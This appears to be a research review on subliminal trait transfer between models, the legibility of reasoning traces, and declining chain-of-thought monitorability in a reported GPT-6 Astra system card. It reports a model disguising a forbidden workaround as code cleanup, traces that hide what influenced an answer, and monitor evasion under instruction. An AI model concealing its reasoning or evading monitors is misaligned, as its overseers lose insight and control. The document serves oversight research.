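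Hughes (2026) reports in the *Live Science* article *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that the student in the original study chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% without the teacher's influence. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student.

van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the experiment with three small open models. When a Qwen model trained on numbers from an ordinary copy of itself, it named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 0.06% of its answers. When the numbers came from a copy whose instructions favored Trump, the figure was about 78%. Sequences of chess moves also passed on preferences, though less strongly.

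The influence is hard to see in the data. A simple classifier could barely distinguish numbers written by a teacher with a preference for pandas from control numbers. It scored 0.53 on the measure Lee and colleagues used, where chance is 0.50 and their own classifier scored 0.987. A more complex classifier might do better, but no individual number was an obvious sign of pandas.

The effect was smaller in a Gemma model than in Qwen, and almost absent in a Ministral model. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's preferred animal. This replication used only numbers and chess moves, so it doesn't show how strongly traits pass through reasoning traces.

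### Why a shared starting point matters

There is a short mathematical argument for why the effect is strongest between relatives. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, the numbers that determine a network's behavior. A little training on the trait changes the teacher's weights by *d*. Its output on any unrelated input then changes by about J*d*, where the matrix J describes how the output depends on the weights.

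The student now takes one small training step to make its output more like the teacher's. If the training minimizes the squared difference between the outputs, this step is proportional to JᵀJ*d*. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then proportional to

*d* · (JᵀJ*d*) = |J*d*|²

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, and it usually moves the student somewhat closer to the trait. If the student starts with different weights from the teacher, its outputs depend on them through a different matrix, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

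The argument covers only one small training step, whereas real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The student learned to copy only the teacher outputs that didn't represent any digit, yet it still acquired the trait. In this kind of experiment, the student may train on random noise and never see a digit (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026). Kitkana and Arora found that the direction that improved the copying and the direction that improved the trait stayed weakly aligned throughout training, and that this alignment helped the student acquire the trait.

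*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed mechanism for language models. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student can predict those numbers better if it learns a similar shift, which also makes it favor cats. When the researchers reversed this shift in trained students, more than half of the trait-related behavior disappeared.

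Two unrelated models represent cats by different internal directions, so a shift that explains the numbers one model writes may not explain the numbers the other writes. Blank and colleagues found that applying OLMo's directions for a set of traits made OLMo worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same traits.

### Exceptions and limits

Unrelated students can also pick up a teacher's preferences to a small degree. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. These figures come from one training run per setting, but smaller runs with two repeats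 showed the same gap. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found statistically significant transfer of preferences for trees and colors between models from the Pythia and OLMo families.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two studies suggesting that ordinary language may carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. Reasoning traces consist largely of ordinary language, so a trait might pass through them to unrelated students too. Such an influence would be too subtle for the filter to catch, but it would not be specific to one model.

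Even between related models, the effect can depend on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when training could change all the weights, and Blank and colleagues report the same limit. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so it is unclear whether this limit applies to the OpenAI models in the original study.

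The student's instructions also matter. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same general instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when it had none. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%.

A trait can remain in the network even when the answers no longer show it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through a chain of ten Qwen students, each trained on numbers generated by the one before. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 55.6% in the first student to 21.1% in the tenth. Without the usual instructions, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but a probe could still detect the preference in their activations.

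### Learning from a trace and reading one

Subliminal learning doesn't explain what happens when a receiver reads a trace. Training changes a student's weights over thousands of examples, so tiny regularities in the text can add up. A receiver usually reads only one trace, and its weights stay the same. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports in *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu* that the original study found no such effect when a model was only shown the teacher's output. Hidden traits are therefore unlikely to explain why Pal and colleagues' receivers agreed after reading the same trace, especially since those models came from different developers.

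The effect complicates the evidence from training, because part of a student's improvement after training on a relative's traces may come from something that no reader could find in the words. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that skills can spread this way. They trained a Qwen teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests, after filtering out anything about counting letters or spelling. The copy's accuracy at letter counting rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

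In another setup, which trained only the network's attention components, the student reached 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%, so the student still lacked much of the teacher's skill.

An unfamiliar skill was harder to pass on. The researchers trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated network. A student model learned part of this skill from unrelated text, but only if its training data included the probabilities the teacher had assigned to possible next words. When trained on the words alone, the student learned the format of the answers but not how to predict them. The text of a trace doesn't include those probabilities.

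Subliminal learning can't explain most of the benefit of training on traces, because R1's output also improved Qwen and Llama models that don't share its starting network. To test whether relatives benefit more, researchers could train students of similar ability from several families on the same traces. Gains in every family would suggest that the traces contain widely usable content, and consistently larger gains for the teacher's relatives would suggest that the traces also carry something specific to that family.

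### When traces are too hard for the student

A student can also fail to learn from a trace because the reasoning is too long or too difficult. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue et al., 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters didn't consistently benefit from long traces or from larger teachers. They learned much better from a mix of long and short traces, or a mix of traces from larger and smaller models, than from either kind alone.

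*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) describes later work with similar findings. Even a small amount of long reasoning in the training data can sharply reduce a small student's performance, and the strongest teacher isn't always the best one. Some researchers have blended teachers to produce a style between long reasoning and none. Students typically learn most from a teacher somewhere in the middle.

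A strong model's text is less useful to another model than to itself, but this problem mainly affects small students, so it is more likely to come from a mismatch in ability than from model-specific content. If strong models wrote in private codes, larger students from other families should struggle as well. A trace for the coat problem might jump from "120 is 80% of it" straight to 150. A student that can't yet divide by 0.8 could memorize the jump without learning how to make it, while a more capable student could fill in the missing step.

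Length may also cause problems by itself. A small model that imitates long traces has to keep track of more text, and it may learn to write "wait" and start a check without being able to do the check correctly.

Bhambri and colleagues found that R1's rambling traces worked best for most of the models they trained, so simpler traces are not always better. The best kind of trace may depend on the task as well as the student model. Even if one small model learns nothing from a trace, the trace may still contain steps that many other solvers can use.

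### Have researchers found hidden codes?

Subliminal learning isn't an example of the private code that Levy and colleagues imagined. The teacher can complete its task without the owl-related pattern in its numbers, and nothing suggests that it later reads the pattern. Researchers also gave the teacher the trait deliberately.

Neither *ReasonOps* nor the experiments on transfer and subliminal learning found a private code in the reasoning traces of an ordinarily trained model. This is only weak evidence that no such code exists, because these studies weren't designed to look for one.

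*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the subliminal signal. Reasoning traces seem much less sensitive to their exact wording, since Zhao and colleagues' Swahili and Telugu traces usually became more useful after translation into English.

A code that carried only a small part of the reasoning would be harder to rule out. A model might write a readable solution and also use certain phrases to keep track of something else. Other models could then follow the solution without interpreting the code, and translating the trace might remove the code with little effect on accuracy.

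Strange wording, which can develop during reinforcement learning, isn't proof of a code either. The words might have a private meaning, but they might also be abbreviations another reader could learn, or habits that don't affect the answer.

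## Does further training make traces harder for others to read?

Reinforcement learning can leave odd wording in a trace even if the wording has no hidden meaning. If longer training produces more odd wording, we can't rely on experiments with today's traces to predict how well other readers will understand later ones.

### Pressures in both directions

Rewarding a correct final answer makes the whole attempt more likely, including any garbled passage that happens to come before the answer. This reward does not push the model back towards text that others can follow.

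A penalty on length goes further, because it rewards a model for leaving things out. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0001 for each token, so a step of 100 tokens lowers the score by 0.01. The model then scores higher on average without the step, unless omitting it lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. The model can most easily omit steps it can carry out in its activations, but a weaker reader may be unable to do the same. Roytburg and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a trace contains only what the model can't represent internally.

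There are also reasons to expect traces to stay readable. Models start from human language, which already has ways to state a condition, raise a doubt or return to an earlier result. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning made traces more likely to lead different models to the same answer.

The algorithm that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero weakly discourages changes in wording by applying a small penalty when the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of a reference copy. But according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400 steps. The wording could therefore drift gradually while staying close to the current reference.

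R1-Zero had no length penalty, and its traces grew longer. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, both response length and accuracy jumped.

### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

DeepSeek found R1-Zero's traces hard to read and blamed their mixture of languages on the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese. For R1, the developers first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style that people find natural. They then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward:

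language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

DeepSeek added a language reward to R1's reward for the answer. It equaled the share of words in the trace that were in the language of the question, so a 200-word trace with 180 words in English would earn 0.9 for an English question. The language reward slightly lowered performance, which DeepSeek accepted because people prefer traces in one language. This loss reflects the language reward alone, not the other steps DeepSeek took to make R1 readable.

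The reward only counts words, so a paragraph of unconnected English words would get the maximum score. Any improvement in how well the steps connect must therefore come from something else, perhaps the conversational examples.

Mixing languages is also a mild form of illegibility. A person who reads only English can't follow a trace that switches to Chinese halfway, but many language models can. Zhao and colleagues found that traces could still help or mislead a model when the question was in another language. R1-Zero's mixing was therefore probably a bigger obstacle for people than for other models.

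### Gibberish, or a faulty copy?

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on graduate-level science questions and used GPT-4o to score their traces for illegibility. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible passages before answering in ordinary prose. In one chemistry problem, R1 wrote that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", and later passages were mostly unrelated words. Illegibility tended to increase towards the end of a trace and on harder questions.

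The exception for Claude is hard to interpret because Anthropic usually gives developers summaries instead of raw traces. But DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was made from, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning caused R1's illegibility.

The result for R1 depended on which company ran the model. Jose had paid a hosting company called Targon to run R1, which is an open-weight model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test with Jose's code and a different host, Novita.

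| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. None of the Novita traces looked like gibberish. On the questions where Targon's traces had been least legible, R1 answered wrongly 78% of the time on Targon and 48% on Novita. The most likely explanation is that Targon's copy of the model was damaged or badly configured. DeepSeek itself no longer offers R1, so there is no official version to compare against. Jose acknowledged in a reply that the rerun was convincing and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

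Jose thought his results for another model, Alibaba's QwQ, were less likely to depend on the host, though he wasn't confident. When he cut QwQ's traces at the first illegible passage and made the model answer, the number of wrong answers rose by 36%. He concluded that QwQ made some use of the illegible text. However, the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later, and models often do worse when their traces end early. Cutting readable traces at the same points would have shown how much of the increase came from ending the traces early.

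Jose also compared 100 attempts at each question. The correlation between the legibility of QwQ's trace and the correctness of its answer averaged only 0.06 across questions. If the model had developed a private language that worked better than English, its less legible attempts should have succeeded more often. Jose suggests the strange tokens might instead be "vestigial", meaning that they no longer contain the reasoning but the model still benefits from the forward passes they trigger.

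Odd words in a trace can have ordinary meanings. Traces from OpenAI's o3 contain unusual uses of "watchers", "vantage" and "marinade". As Jose notes, other traces use "watchers" for the people who oversee the model, so a reader who has seen enough such traces could learn the term. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, reinforcement learning produced traces full of strange text, but they usually also contained a small amount of legible reasoning that solved the problem. This suggests that the models had not learned to encode their reasoning. Another solver could use the legible part if the surrounding text didn't distract it.

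### GPT-6 Astra writes less

The best evidence about a current commercial model comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026). It reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect what a model did or what influenced it. The document's change log, which runs to September 29, lists no revisions to these results.

For the main comparison, OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a range of tasks that gave them no incentive to hide anything. A second copy of Sol, the monitor, then answered a question about each attempt, such as whether a hint had changed the answer or which mathematical theorem the model had used. The monitor's score fell if it missed cases or raised false alarms.

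When the monitor could read only the prompt and the trace, it did worse with Astra than with Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the overall gap was due to Astra's shorter traces, more of which were empty or nearly empty. The gap was smaller for longer traces, and in three of the tests it mostly disappeared.

It didn't close in two others, one about destructive actions and one about patients' opinions in health queries. In both, information that OpenAI had added to the task changed Astra's answers, but the trace gave an argument that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, even though its traces revealed less. In a coding test, Astra's traces tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol's described it more openly as bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

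OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute also measured two abilities that could make traces less informative. The first is controlling the trace, tested by asking the model to follow an instruction while it reasons, such as using only lowercase letters. The second is solving mathematics problems without a trace. The institute expresses this second ability as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to solve problems on which the model has a 50% success rate.

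| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction, OpenAI's test (traces of 750–1,250 tokens) | 60.9% | 16.1% |
| Followed the instruction, the institute's test | 93% | 48% |
| Time horizon without a trace | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate its time horizon. The institute also had limited time and didn't test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

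Two of OpenAI's examples show how a model's control over its trace can affect how useful the trace is to others. In one, Astra had to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while it solved a physics problem. The trace is ugly, but it contains equations that another solver could use. In the other, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without thinking about the question. Its trace describes sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug and contains no milestones, but its answer was still correct. Astra could write about something else because the question only required it to recall a name.

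Astra still needs its trace on harder problems, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model can hide the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. The institute could generally understand Astra's raw traces, although they were more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. The institute expects that some of these phrases would make sense with more context. It also has preliminary evidence that traces become less legible later in a long task.

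OpenAI also ran tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitors, and Astra sometimes succeeded. These tests show only what Astra can do when told to. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules.

### What caused the decline?

Astra and Sol differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The closest thing to a before-and-after test is OpenAI's observation that Astra's control over its trace increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI doesn't know why, but it is fairly confident that direct grading of traces wasn't an important cause and quite confident that changes in the network's design weren't either. It found that control increased along with the ability to work without a trace.

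*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, argues that greater capability explains only part of the decline. On the earlier trend, a model as capable as Astra should have had a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes without a trace, far below Astra's 30.9. The commentary suggests that the decline may also be due to training data containing many descriptions of companies reading traces, or to the network's design, which uses a technique called recurrent depth.

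A network with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers more than once before producing each token. This lets the model do more consecutive steps of computation before it has to write anything. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses only a little recurrence, and OpenAI believes the effect on monitorability was small. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because they expect other companies to extend the technique until nobody can read how a model reasons.

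### How skilled does the reader have to be?

A shorter trace can still be useful to a reader who can fill in what it leaves out. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that strong models could use very compact traces from frontier models with little loss, while weaker models benefited less from them.

Roytburg and colleagues found a similar pattern for weak receivers when they compared traces from 12 models. The six models with the shortest traces ranked lowest for usefulness. Google's Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average and came seventh, while Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 and came second. Length explains only part of the ranking, because the ranking adjusted for length still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original.

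A compact trace for the coat problem might consist only of "(132 − 12) / 0.8". That line is a milestone for a reader who knows that the discount comes off the old price and can therefore see why the division is there. A reader inclined to add 20% to the sale price, as in the false start that led to 144, gets the right calculation but no reason to believe it.

Any solver that understands discounts, whichever developer trained it, can use the compact line, whereas a private code would shut out even skilled readers who lacked the key. A milestone may therefore be shared, but only among sufficiently skilled readers.

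The milestone test requires receivers that are neither too weak nor too strong to benefit from a step, and compression raises the minimum skill they need. A step that helps no small receivers might still help stronger ones, so researchers should report the range of receiver skill they tested.

The lower limit matters for oversight too, because monitors are often weaker than the models they watch. Roytburg and colleagues found that traces more useful to weak receivers were also somewhat easier for weak monitors to verify in mathematics and logic, though less so when the reasoning depended on facts. OpenAI's monitor for Astra was Sol, a very capable model, so a weaker monitor or a person might get less from the same traces.

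### Reasoning without text

Some researchers want models to reason without text, which leaves no trace for anyone else to read. Normally, a model feeds only the chosen token back in as input for the next step. In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model instead feeds back its hidden vector, the list of numbers from which it would have computed the next token's probabilities. The model then doesn't have to settle on particular words, and theoretical work suggests that one vector can represent several possible lines of reasoning at once.

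Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, try a compromise. For each layer of the network and each entry *v* in the model's vocabulary, they estimate a direction *d*ᵥ, based on how a change at that layer affects the model's later output. They then approximate a hidden vector *h* as a weighted sum of these directions:

*h* ≈ Σ *a*ᵥ*d*ᵥ, with every *a*ᵥ ≥ 0

The method favors solutions where most weights are zero. The model carries only the weights forward, and an earlier layer combines them with its own directions to build the vector that starts the next cycle. Partway through the coat problem, the largest weights might belong to "discount", "old" and "eighty" (an invented example). A person could read these labels, but Wu and colleagues caution that they don't form a sentence and needn't be complete concepts. In their tests on mathematics, science, programming and path-finding, the method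 did at least as well as the best other hidden-vector method. A version with some extra training scored highest among all the methods they compared.

Hidden vectors can contain steps that look like milestones. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer network with CODI, a method that teaches a model to replace written steps with a fixed number of hidden vectors, six in this case. The task was to update a number repeatedly with the rule

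*s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁ × *x*ₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first value is 6. The second is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. Liang and Pan could read the intermediate value, here 5, from the hidden vectors. They also gave the network a wrong second input and then restored the correct activations at the start of the hidden reasoning, which brought back the right answer. The network was therefore using the intermediate value.

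With three updates, they found both intermediate values. With four or more, they could reliably find only the last one or two. One reason may be that this rule allows the network to discard information. When the modulus is 50, multiplying 1, 6 or 11 by 10 always gives 10, so the network no longer has to store which of the three it had. When the modulus is prime, multiplying by anything except zero keeps different values distinct. With a prime modulus, the network's accuracy fell and the signs of step-by-step reasoning largely disappeared. A larger network might do better, but a written trace of the same task would list every value, and another solver could continue from any of them.

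Different models probably could not share hidden vectors directly. Two copies of one network could, but unrelated networks represent the same concept with different directions, as Blank and colleagues found with Qwen and OLMo. Their vectors may also differ in length. Researchers could train a converter between two models, but each new pair might need its own, whereas any language model can take in text. By the definition used here, most hidden-vector reasoning would be a model-specific artifact.

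The weights in J-CoT might be an exception, because they belong to vocabulary entries rather than to positions in one network's activations. A second model with the same vocabulary could combine the weights with its own directions and try to continue the reasoning. Wu and colleagues show mathematically when weights can pass between layers of one model with little error, but not that they can pass between models. Handing the weights to a second model partway through a problem, as in the transfer experiments, would test whether they can.

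### Should developers protect readable traces?

In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues think developers should try to keep traces readable. They call the ability to monitor traces fragile and urge developers to consider how training and design decisions affect it. Several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

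Kambhampati and colleagues' argument leads to the opposite view. If the readable meaning of a trace is accidental, keeping traces readable maintains an illusion and encourages people to trust answers they should check by other means.

OpenAI's results count against the strong form of this objection. Monitors that could read the trace did much better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs, so the text contained information about what the models did. But in the health queries, an argument that looked independent hid the influence of the patient's opinion, which is the kind of illusion that worries Kambhampati and colleagues. The objection is also weaker for someone who only wants to continue a solution and can check each step without knowing whether it produced the answer.

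Developers who want readable traces also have to decide whether to reward readability in training. Jose suspects that this wouldn't hurt performance much, because illegible text didn't seem to work better than legible text. But he warns that it could teach a model to write traces that look good without changing how it reasons. DeepSeek took some of this risk in training R1. It judged helpfulness only from the final response, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but it judged harmlessness from the trace as well. That could teach a model to leave harmful intentions out of its trace. The reward for keeping to one language seems safer, since a model can satisfy it without hiding anything.

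OpenAI says it keeps traces away from automated graders during training. For Astra, it is "fairly confident" that there were "no significant direct CoT grading pressures". Indirect pressures are still possible, because the same network writes the trace and the answer, so rewarding polished answers might also change how it writes traces. If OpenAI is right about Astra, keeping graders away from traces isn't enough to keep the traces informative.

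OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the change, including training that encourages informative traces without rewarding concealment. It is also studying monitors that read activations instead of text, and says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it has other ways to show that its models behave well. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants an industry-wide standard because other companies might go further than OpenAI. Such a standard would have to specify who or what must be able to read the traces, since a trace that Sol can follow may be too compressed for a weaker monitor or a person.
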